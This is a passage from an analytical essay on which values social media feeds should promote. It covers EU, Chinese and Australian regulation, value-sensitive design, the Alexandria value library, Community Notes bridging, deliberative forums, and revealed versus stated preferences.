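The European Union, China and Australia have each turned some version of these ideas into law. The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest to the human-rights view. Article 27 requires platforms that use a recommender to set out its main parameters in their terms and conditions, explain why some count for more than others, and describe any options for changing them. Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess every year whether their systems contribute to illegal content, threaten fundamental rights, elections or public debate, or seriously harm people's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, if necessary by adapting the recommender. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that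 doesn't rely on profiling, roughly the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like.

None of these articles determines how to rank one harmless, lawful post against another. X could keep giving a reply several times the weight of a like, as long as it explained its parameters and dealt with the risks.

In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X. The fine concerned paid blue ticks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not ranking. In January 2026 the Commission widened another investigation of X to include its switch to a recommender based on the language model Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the act through addictive design, including endless scrolling and a highly personalised recommender. Earlier, in October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta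 to let Dutch users keep a feed not based on profiling once they had chosen it, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back.

China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, which came into force in March 2022, require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientation" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6). Providers must also actively display content that fits this orientation in prominent places, such as home screens, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows (Article 11). A 2020 regulation gives a better idea of what that content is. Its list of material to encourage has Xi Jinping Thought and Communist Party policies near the top and the "core socialist values" further down.

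Those values include freedom, equality, justice and democracy, so their wording overlaps a good deal with the Universal Declaration. But a Chinese platform that promoted a call for multi-party elections as an expression of democracy would soon be in trouble. Gabriel has the same worry about codes of AI ethics. He cites a review of 84 codes, which found that they converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what those principles mean and how to apply them.

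Other parts of the Chinese provisions could appear in an EU law. Article 17 requires that users be able to switch recommendations off or choose a version that ignores their personal characteristics. Article 8 bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. The Labor government secured the votes by agreeing with the Greens to let users sue platforms directly, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The part that affects feeds most directly was announced in September, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*. Platforms would have to notify all users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow.

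Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described this as a move to chronological defaults, but that overstates the plan. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that users would choose which accounts supply their posts, but the plan doesn't specify how platforms must order them. A platform might still put a user's most provocative friends first. The choice isn't available yet, though Parliament has given the communications minister the power to require it and the department is consulting on the rules. The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that the Greens and safety campaigners had wanted a non-algorithmic feed by default, with an opt-out, but the September draft did not go that far.

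The wider duty is to provide a safe online environment as far as is reasonably practicable. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists recommenders and endless feeds as features with "negative behavioural impacts". Lawyers at Lander & Rogers explain that under the draft such features must not operate for children under 16 on social media. This rule would apply to a recommender whether it promoted kindness or rage. Commentators at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought the draft's idea of safety too narrow to cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, which are central to the European act. The opposition's Sarah Henderson instead complained that the law threatens free expression because it relies on "undefined concepts of harm".

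| | Content that must rank higher | Main harms to prevent | Choice for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | None | Illegal content; risks to fundamental rights, elections, health and well-being | A version without profiling, on the largest platforms |
| China | Content with "mainstream value orientation", in prominent places | Illegal content; addiction and excessive spending | Recommendations off, or a version that ignores personal characteristics |
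| Australia | None | Serious harm, especially to children | A default feed of followed accounts, once the minister makes rules |

All three governments want people to be able to avoid personalised recommendations and are worried about compulsive use. Only China specifies what should come first. As Gabriel's trade-off would more or less predict, governments agree more readily on what to prevent than on what to promote.

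But three laws are weak evidence of a worldwide consensus. Governments copy each other, and as Sen pointed out, they don't always share their people's values. An overlapping consensus requires the people themselves to endorse the principles, and censorship makes it hard to tell whether people in China do. Gabriel adds that people should still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. It is too early to know whether Australians will, since platforms there have a twelve-month transition. The clearest point of agreement, that users should be able to opt out of personalised recommendations, gives designers no guidance on how to rank posts for users who don't.

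## The view that no single set fits, so users and communities should choose

Pluralists would let users choose the values that order their own feeds, or let communities choose for their members. They needn't be relativists, who think that right and wrong depend entirely on one's culture. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of value pluralism, thought that liberty and equality are both real goods that conflict, and that no common scale shows how much of one to give up for the other. Similarly, a pluralist can accept that everybody recognises tradition and independence as values, yet refuse to set how much weight each gets in everybody's feed.

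### The dispute in value-sensitive design

Technology designers were debating whether one set of values fits everyone before most of today's social networks existed. Batya Friedman and others at the University of Washington have been developing value-sensitive design since the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) hold that certain values are universal, though cultures express them differently. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms, but their conventions give people some privacy.

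Friedman and colleagues also listed twelve values they thought deserved special attention from designers: human welfare, property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. They warned that the list left out many others, including compassion, humour, devotion and musicality.

Critics worried that designers would follow the list and forget the warning. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that the list favoured values that computer researchers already studied over those of the people who would use a system. They preferred to start with the users, for instance by asking them to take photographs and talk about the pictures. David Saab had argued in 2008 that privacy and autonomy belong to individualist cultures, while other cultures care more about the cohesion of the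 group. The igloo example is compatible with Saab's point, because the Inuit conventions are evidence that people recognise privacy even where no walls separate them, but not that they would put it ahead of cohesion.

Alan Borning, who had helped to write the list, later joined the critics. In 2012 he and Michael Muller warned that people who believe in universal values sometimes conclude that their own group is the keeper of those values and should impose them on others. They suspected that the commitment to universal values had also discouraged researchers from using value-sensitive design. They still thought a list can remind a hurried designer of something she would otherwise forget. But they wanted readers to know that Western, upper-middle-class academics had written this one, and they wanted value-sensitive design to take no position on whether values are universal.

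Noëmi Manders-Huits made the opposite complaint in 2011, arguing that value-sensitive design gives designers no way to tell moral values from wishes and whims. Friedman and colleagues' examples of what people find important in life include both good science and morning tea. A designer who only asks people what matters to them will hear about both, and needs some other reason to treat them differently. The same problem arises in any feed whose users choose the values.

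### How Stray and colleagues made their list

Stray and colleagues think a complete list of values is probably impossible, and they took roughly the modest approach that Borning and Muller recommended. They started with a survey of AI ethics policies, a large BBC study of users, a compilation of well-being measures, and an IEEE procedure for ethical design. They then invited members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of about 100 organisations, to a workshop. Of the 29 participants who described themselves in a survey, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities.

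To offset the group's American bias, the organisers drew on African philosophy, the ethics of care (a feminist tradition that starts from people's responsibilities for each other), and a set of virtues for a technological age proposed by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They added every value that came up in the workshop transcripts or the participants' suggested reading, then merged and edited the list over several rounds. The additions made the list broader, but they came from reading material, and most of the workshop participants were American.

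The finished list has six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. An early version from 2022 discussed only the first five. The sixth covers progress, labour, tradition, the environment and duty, so a designer who relied on the early discussion could easily have overlooked tradition.

How the editors divided the themes also matters. Well-being has eleven entries and safety has one, so if a designer gave every entry the same weight, well-being would count eleven times as much as safety, although nobody at the workshop had decided that it should.

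### Alexandria's 78 values

If no list is complete, a designer can combine several and let users pick from them. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) did this with a browser extension that reorders a person's feed on X. They took three systems from psychology: Rokeach's survey, Hofstede's dimensions and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Three more came from research on online platforms: Stray and colleagues' list, a study of what Reddit users value in their communities, and a study of how people respond to tourist boards on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

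| Source | At the start | After filtering | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues' list | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Rokeach | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Hofstede (some dimensions split into opposites) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Reddit communities | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 146 | 111 | 78 |

(The researchers give the starting total as 145, one fewer than their own breakdown.)

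Two of the researchers kept only the values that passed three tests. A value had to concern a post's content, which excluded control over one's recommender. It had to be identifiable from a single post, which excluded diversity of content. And it could not depend heavily on the judge's taste, which excluded personal preferences.

They then rewrote the definitions so that a language model could apply them to any post. For example, the Weibo study had defined "caring for others" partly by the kind of tourist-board post people were replying to. The new definition mentions only concern for others' health and happiness.

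To find duplicates, Kolluri and colleagues collected posts from the feeds of 100 X users, had the model label them, and measured how strongly each pair of values correlated. When the correlation was 0.6 or more, they kept the first value and dropped the second. They dropped "happiness", for example, because it overlapped so much with "cheerful". But the correlation depends on what people post. If most posts about courage on X were also about the army, the method might merge courage with national security, even though a firefighter might want to see posts about one and not the other. Kolluri and colleagues accept that they may have merged some distinct values to shorten the list.

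The filters removed things a pluralist should care about, such as variety across a feed. Ten excellent posts can still make a monotonous feed if they all argue the same point, and scoring each post separately can't detect this. The library has a value called diversity, but it means respect for cultural differences, so a user who set it to the maximum could get ten posts that all praise multiculturalism.

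It is unclear whether Kolluri and colleagues kept accuracy as a value. They give it as an example of one they dropped, because checking a fact requires looking beyond the post, but it also appears in the final library. A model that is given only the post and can't look anything up might well rate a confident account of a fake cancer cure as accurate.

To test the labels, the researchers took two values from each system and asked five people in the United States to rate 30 posts for each value. The model's ratings matched the people's average rating on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% for restraint to 100% for basic bodily needs. On a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), the model's rating differed from the human average by 0.45, while one person's rating differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. So the model predicts how a group of Americans will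 rate a post at least as well as one American does, but people elsewhere may rate it differently.

In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system, when somebody opens X, the extension gathers about 70 posts from the "For You" feed. The model rates each post on every value the user has chosen, and the extension multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results. Suppose a user sets "cheerful" to 1 and "tradition" to −0.5. A photograph of a woman eating a mango might rate 2 for cheerful and 0 for tradition, scoring 2.0. An equally cheerful post about a very traditional wedding would rate 2 for both and score 1.0, so it would appear below the mango. The process takes five to ten seconds. X has already chosen the 70 posts, largely by predicted engagement, and the extension cannot add posts that X left out.

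### What users did with the library

Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 Americans. Each tried one of the six systems without knowing that a larger library existed, and then tried the full library. Ten preferred the full library, though everyone used it second, so extra practice may explain part of the preference. Some participants became more aware of what was in their feeds. One noticed the value "obedient", thought of videos by "trad wives", who promote traditional gender roles in marriage, and decided these were not for her.

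The second study had 257 participants, all living in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 44 of them to the full library and the other 213 to a single system, then let everyone adjust their feeds for ten minutes. People with the full library used about half of its values on average, and nearly a third used even the least popular one, "committing". Kolluri and colleagues conclude that users need a large library, but people paid to try a tool for ten minutes may well explore more of it than they would need.

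The directions in which they moved the weights are more revealing:

| Value | Promoted by | Demoted by |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 73% | 16% |
| Cheerful | 50% | 5% |
| Spam, reposts and bots | 9% | 43% |
| A world at peace | 39% | 41% |
| Tradition and history | 27% | 30% |
| Environmental sustainability | 20% | 20% |

Participants largely agreed that they wanted knowledgeable, cheerful posts and less spam, but they split almost evenly on tradition and the environment, which are much more political. This is decent evidence for pluralism, since they disagreed even though they all lived in one country and used the same platform. It also suggests that a platform could safely promote a few qualities for nearly everyone and let users choose among the contested values.

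Many of the 41% of participants who seemed to oppose world peace probably just wanted fewer posts about war. A weight on a value may therefore reflect what somebody wants to read about, which is closer to a preference than to a value. Kolluri and colleagues see a risk that a library of values could become a set of topic filters, like those for sport or pop culture.

Participants' choices also depended on the options they were given. Those who had only one system gave world peace an average weight of 0.62, while those with the full library gave it −0.02. For equality, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options found values that expressed what they wanted more precisely, such as tolerance or compassion instead of equality. But people with few options may also use whatever is available. In either case, whoever selects the options has some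 influence over what users appear to value.

The full library of 78 values didn't cover every value that participants named. In the groups with a single system, 84 responses named a missing value, and the library had a counterpart for 55 of them. It had none for "queerness" or "great wealth accumulation", though Schwartz's list, a quarter as long, does include wealth.

### Letting communities choose

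Few people will want to weight 78 values, and some of what people value online belongs to a group. Reddit consists of many thousands of communities, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of how Reddit's moderators handle AI-generated posts, describes how the company sets rules for the whole site and each community adds and enforces its own. Communities for creating content are the most likely to have rules about AI, while those for emotional support are less likely to. A single rule for the whole site would probably suit one kind of community better than the other.

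Galen Weld, Amy Zhang and Tim Althoff asked 212 Reddit users to describe, in their own words, what they valued in the communities they belonged to. The researchers sorted the answers, which covered 627 communities, into 29 kinds of value under nine headings, including content quality, trust and community size. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) praises the quality of this work but notes that the survey was small and that its respondents may not be typical.

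Alexandria's filters removed 20 of the 29 entries on Weld's list. Some, such as the size of a community, can't be seen in a post. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), which extracted values from highly upvoted Reddit comments, similarly classes 11 of the 29 as undetectable in the text of a comment. One of these is adherence to norms, which can't be judged without knowing the community's rules. For example, a joke about death may be welcome in a comedy forum but cruel in a group for widows. Alexandria nevertheless rates posts for adherence to norms, so the model has to guess which norms apply.

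Communities can avoid this problem by building their own feeds. Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, has allowed this since 2023. Anyone can run a program that selects and orders public posts, and Bluesky's app shows the result to subscribers. One feed favours people who seldom post, so that frequent posters don't drown them out. Rudy Fraser started another, Blacksky, which gathers posts by Black users. People who would never touch a slider can subscribe to a feed made by someone they trust. The builder can also make the feed diverse as a whole, which Alexandria can't do because it scores posts one at a time.

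If a community chooses its own values, someone still has to make the choice on its behalf. In an earlier survey of 2,769 Reddit users, Weld and his colleagues found that moderators wanted their communities to be much less democratic than other members did. If the elders of a town ran its feed, they could rank a post in favour of marrying within the faith above one by a woman who married out. A daughter who disagreed could switch to another feed more easily than she could leave the town, but her relatives might stay with the elders' feed and never see her side.

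### Objections to leaving it to choice

Most users may never choose anything. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. They also cite research in which fake controls made people more satisfied, and other research in which people failed to notice even large effects of real ones. The interviews about Alexandria are weak evidence that it works, because participants could feel in control without being so. A separate test by Kolluri and colleagues is more reassuring. They showed three language models pairs of feeds, along with the user's chosen values, and the models identified the reordered feed 71.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

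People may also ignore controls because they have learned that they do little. The Mozilla Foundation reported in 2022 that pressing "not interested" on YouTube prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations. One of Alexandria's interviewees similarly complained that, even after using such buttons, a single wrong turn brought the old topics back. So if people ignore weak controls, that doesn't show they would ignore good ones. Australia's plan to have every user pick a default feed would help with inertia, but picking one of two feeds is much easier than weighting dozens of values. Pluralism also gives platforms little guidance on what default to set for people who make no choice.

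People who choose the values their feeds promote may shut out everyone they disagree with. Kolluri and colleagues point out that values correlate with politics, so a conservative who promotes tradition and a liberal who promotes equality could end up with feeds that hardly overlap. They worry about a value-based filter bubble, though they add that choice could also help people escape the bubble created by engagement-based ranking. Their participants don't seem to have wanted a bubble. On average, participants promoted "broadminded", and slightly more of them promoted than demoted posts that challenge other posts. But participants knew that researchers were recording their choices, and ten minutes is too short to show what they would choose after a bad week of political news. Researchers would need to follow users for months to find out.

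The most difficult cases involve harm. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos are bad for people like her, but she asks for more of them. A pluralist could treat her request as her own choice or as a symptom of her illness. A feed can also affect people who have no say in it. Six of the 44 people with Alexandria's full library promoted the value "offensive, abusive, harassing content or behaviors". Its definition is loose enough that some of them may have wanted posts that condemn abuse. But if a man fills his feed with insults aimed at a particular woman, and joins in, his choice harms her and she cannot change his settings.

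Reddit handles such cases with site-wide rules that no community can vote away. A pluralist platform needs similar rules, and it can't leave them to individual choice because they exist to limit what individuals and communities may choose. Kolluri and colleagues face a version of this problem. They imagine a marketplace in which users and communities propose new values for others to adopt, but they leave open whether a committee should review the proposals, who should moderate them, and whether anyone could call the moderators' criteria "universal".

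## The view that people can agree on a procedure instead of a list

The daughter who wants to marry outside her family's faith and the uncle who objects may never agree on how much weight a feed should give tradition, but they could still agree on a fair way to decide. Voters usually accept the winner of an election even if they dislike her policies, and proceduralists hope that users could accept a feed in the same way. This requires less agreement than an overlapping consensus on human rights, because people only have to share a method. A method can also deal with questions that nobody foresaw when drawing up a list.

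Platforms have tried two kinds of procedure, bridging and deliberation. Bridging uses ratings from many people to find what opposing groups both approve of. Deliberation gives a smaller group the time and information to work out a recommendation.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively or cooperate. A platform can't observe understanding or trust directly, so it needs a proxy. They find diverse approval, or approval from people who normally disagree with each other, the most promising. They are more doubtful about simply showing people posts from the other side, since some research suggests this can make relations worse.

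If 70% of users belong to one camp, a post that delights them and infuriates everyone else has majority approval but little diverse approval. People can also approve of a post without agreeing with it. A mother might write that she had misgivings about her daughter's mixed marriage but danced at the wedding anyway. Users who share her misgivings and users who find them silly might both like the post. A bridging feed would then rank it above the elder's defence of marrying within the faith, if only one side liked the defence.

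### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes on X, which decides whether to show a correction under a post, not how to rank posts. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). When Twitter began the pilot in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, it recommended a note if at least 84% of the ratings were helpful. It switched to bridging on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

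Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how readily raters find notes helpful in general, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides, so it captures the approval expected from shared opinions. The remaining term, iₙ, is the approval left over, and it serves as the note's score. The program is given the table of who rated what, but not who is on the left or the right, and it fits the numbers to reproduce that table as closely as possible, a technique called matrix factorisation.

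Suppose a post shows ballot papers in a ditch and claims they are from last week's election. Note A gives the photograph's real date and links to the newspaper that first printed it. Note B does the same and adds that the poster's party always lies. A hundred people rate both notes. Of these, 70 belong to a camp at +1 on the line and 30 to a camp at −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for each rater.

| | Helpful ratings, larger camp | Helpful ratings, smaller camp | Total | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Score (iₙ) |
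|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 70 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 73 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

For Note B, 0.2 + i + f must equal 1.0 in the larger camp and 0.2 + i − f must equal 0.1 in the smaller one, which gives a score of 0.35 and a viewpoint of 0.45. More people found Note B helpful, but the model attributes much of its support to the raters' opinions. X shows a note if its score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to a few other conditions, so only Note A would appear.

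The example leaves out the penalties that keep these numbers small when there is little data. The penalty on the score is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before raising the note's score. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on the score because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

The penalty also makes the score depend on how many people have rated the note. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty works like giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With k ratings, Note A would score about 0.50 × k/(k + 9), so it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Near the threshold, even a mildly favourable rating can count against a note, because it adds less approval than the threshold requires per rating.

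### Accuracy, coverage and speed

The notes that X shows are mostly accurate, as far as researchers have checked. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, people who saw notes the model had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet. In a separate test on the platform, people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the annotated tweets.

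Wojcik and colleagues also compared bridging with simpler ways of choosing notes. Democrats found the notes chosen by bridging about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about 10 points. This is good evidence for the proceduralists, because the gain was larger among Republicans, who are more likely to think that professional fact-checkers favour one side. Still, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes chosen by bridging helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

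Most notes never appear, though. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that X had shown only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading. Nearly all the others were still waiting for enough favourable or unfavourable ratings from different sides. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found a similar share, 10.85%, in data from June 2026, with large differences between topics:

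| Topic of the note | Share that X showed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Some of the missing notes deserved to fail, but many didn't. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a plainly false rumour that spread on X in 2026, claiming that the mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. About fifty people wrote notes to correct it, but none appeared because the raters couldn't agree. Coverage was also poor around the 2024 European elections. Fact-checkers had identified 894 posts on X as misinformation, and Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* reports that only 11.7% had a note or a similar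 label. Bridging works worst on the topics that divide people most, and best on fraud, which hardly anybody defends.

The notes that do appear tend to be late. In early 2025, half of them came more than 15 hours after the original post. Laprevotte cites research showing that a post has typically received about 80% of its engagement by the time its note appears.

Laprevotte proposes a partial fix, which is to show a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight separate measures, than those of several notes X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have added 35,945. Raters considered these about as good as the notes that only X's rule let through. Notes that both rules accepted would have appeared only 0.9 hours earlier at the median, so the new rule would improve coverage more than speed.

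Using bridging to rank a whole feed would raise another problem. Raters of notes judge whether a note is helpful, whereas people like posts for many reasons. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that rewarding diverse approval might mostly promote cat videos. The baby photograph would rank high in such a feed, and the election question might disappear from it, even if the question was fair. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest combining diverse approval with other signals, including surveys of how users feel about their political opponents.

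### Panels that advise platforms

Deliberation is slower, but it lets people learn about a question before they answer it. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, organisers survey a representative sample. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups and question experts before answering the survey again. Meta has sponsored several deliberative polls, which it calls community forums.

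Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the company's early forums. After a pilot on climate misinformation, Meta brought together over 6,000 people from 32 countries in December 2022 to discuss how far owners of virtual worlds are responsible for protecting people from bullying there. In October 2023, over 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide AI chatbots. A year later, participants in another forum discussed how AI agents should interact with users and personalise their experiences, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*.

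The climate pilot came closest to the question of what a feed should show. None of the later forums was about ranking, and no forum seems to have led to a known change in how Facebook or Instagram ranks posts. Meta credits the first two forums with "rich insights for our product and policy development". It has told Democracy Technologies that it is still working out how best to bring such input into its system. BIT, a behavioural research company that helped run the forums, judged that they produce "concrete and actionable recommendations". But Meta chooses the questions and can ignore the answers, so the participants only advise the company.

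*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes a volunteer food-delivery service that gave its participants more power. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences about how to match deliveries. Each model's ranking of the options counted as a vote, and an option earned more points the higher it was ranked. The resulting algorithm distributed food better, and participants considered it fairer. This shows that ordinary people can set a system's trade-offs, at least where everyone knows what the service is for. The users of a social network don't share a single purpose, and the company has less reason to let them decide.

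The same paper recommends designing recommenders around "informed, deliberative judgment", which here means a user's own reflection rather than a panel's discussion. A platform could show users a summary of the past month's recommendations, give them time to reflect, and ask how well the recommendations matched their goals. The midnight viewer might well decide that he had seen enough videos of politicians shouting. His considered answer may be a better guide than his clicks, but it only resolves a conflict among his own preferences. If the daughter and her uncle still disagree after reflecting, the platform needs another way to decide between them.

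Polis, a tool that Taiwan has used for consultations on digital policy, combines discussion with bridging. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software sorts people who vote alike into two to five groups and shows how much support each statement has in every group. Users could propose and vote on ranking rules this way, but someone would still have to commit to following the result.

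### Whether bridging is neutral

Bridging rewards agreement, and people disagree about how valuable agreement is. It can still look neutral because it doesn't mention any party or value. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that destructive conflict can drive social change. They also point out that people on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a minority.

Imagine that 3% of a network's users belong to a caste whose members can't draw water from the village well, and one of them posts about it. If supporters of both main parties would rather not hear about this, her post gets almost no diverse approval. A false rumour that her caste had poisoned the well might get approval from both sides. A group that small has little influence on where the model draws its line, so the model may not treat the group's disagreement with everyone else as a divide.

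The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, similarly warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that misleading or harmful notes could appear because majority groups agree on them. The original Birdwatch design also put pressure on dissenters by ignoring raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the model's eventual verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that contributors anticipate such penalties and move towards the majority. It proposes weighting raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with others. In a test on Community Notes data, this reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, so protecting dissenters need not make the model worse.

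The outcome also depends on which divide the model finds. The Oversight Board gives the example of a country with a clear liberal–conservative split where contributors' ratings depend more on whether they support a certain soccer star. The model would then look for agreement between his fans and his critics. In all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, however, the model found a divide close to the main political one, though in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes towards elites.

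A single left–right line may still not be enough. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, clearly improved predictions of ratings, while a third added little. Two conservatives may disagree about whether to trust the health ministry. If both find a note on vaccines helpful, their agreement bridges a real divide, but a model with only a left–right line treats them as the same kind of rater. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided the left from the right, X showed 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the second line and 11.7% of those that were most divisive on it.

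If X added the second line to the model, it would still have to decide what to do with these notes. It could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be looser. The choice affects which corrections people see about vaccines and wars, and X can't determine from the ratings which option is right.

Defenders of bridging can reply that no way of ordering a feed is neutral, and that ranking by engagement is already biased towards division. They can also say that when a note fails, the post stays up and nobody has lost the right to speak. This second reply is stronger for notes than for feeds, where the woman's post about the well would rank too low for people to see. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may need additional constraints on what it promotes. One such constraint would be a rule against promoting attacks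 on a caste, and human rights would be an obvious source for it. But people would then have to agree on some values before the procedure starts.

### Whether equal voice is universal

These procedures also depend on values, above all that everyone affected should have an equal say. Community Notes falls well short of this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 1% of the people entitled to write notes wrote 31% of the notes. A minority also casts most of the ratings, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that this minority is more polarised than other raters. Of the 2.3 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, only 1,921 were in Greek, and these received about half as many ratings as the typical note. After adjusting for the number of ratings, they found that X showed Greek notes about as often as others. The main obstacle for Greek users therefore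 seems to be low participation rather than the scoring rule.

More volunteers wouldn't solve the problem everywhere. In a country where someone might be arrested for correcting a minister's post, many people will keep their ratings to themselves, and the notes will reflect the views of those who feel safe. The Oversight Board advised Meta to leave out repressive countries until Meta can show that it protects contributors' privacy. Users with equal votes may also be judging notes by different standards because, as the Board warned, "helpful" may mean different things in different places, especially in translation.

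Some people reject equal voice on principle. In a town that expects its elders to settle disputes, giving a nineteen-year-old the same say as her grandfather on a panel means rejecting the town's view of who should decide. Even some supporters of bridging don't give everyone equal weight. YourView, an Australian site for debating policy, gave more weight to participants whose comments had won support from people who disagreed with them. Most people probably understand the appeal of an equal say, which would make it a recognised value, but they don't all put it ahead of age, expertise or religious authority.

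A proceduralist can argue that equal voice is binding anyway, because anyone who wants more say than others owes them a reason they could accept. The daughter may find this convincing, but her grandfather may answer that experience is such a reason, and that the young will accept it when they are older. If the town voted on whether the elders should decide, counting everyone's vote equally would assume the principle he disputes.

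## Following what people do or what they say they value

Bills of rights, sliders and voting rules all require somebody to decide what a feed should favour. A platform might avoid that decision by giving people whatever they choose to read and watch. The reasoning is that someone who watches two politicians shouting could have clicked on a lecture about tides if he had wanted to see it.

### The case for trusting behaviour

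Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more, because people's answers may not predict what they do and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear.

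Platforms also have far more data on what people click than on what they say they value. Ted Sanders, who used to work on Netflix's recommender, says that only a small fraction of its users rate anything, even with a thumbs up or down. Choices are harder to fake, too, since anyone can tell a survey that they love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour and a half. Sanders contrasts the uplifting documentaries that people say they want with the reality crime shows they watch.

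A gap between what people say they value and what they choose is a problem for anyone who hopes to build feeds on universal values. If people in every country say they value learning but few of them choose lectures, they may agree only because that answer sounds good.

Overriding people's choices for their own good also raises a moral objection, because it is paternalistic. The person doing it is usually an engineer with a degree, while the midnight viewer may have spent ten hours on a building site and want to be entertained. A designer who thinks he ought to be learning about tides instead is probably judging by their own tastes.

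### What people would want with more time

In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon made the opposite case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that the big recommenders maximise clicks and time spent because these are easy to measure, even though they correlate only weakly with what users care about. They wanted recommenders to follow the user's "extrapolated volition", or what the user would want with more information and more time to deliberate. For example, a user could tell the system that he wanted to get fitter or see more of his friends, and it would adjust its recommendations slightly to help.

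This is a reasonable answer to the charge of paternalism. The designer tries to predict what the midnight viewer would choose if he were rested and knew what else was on, rather than deciding what is good for him.

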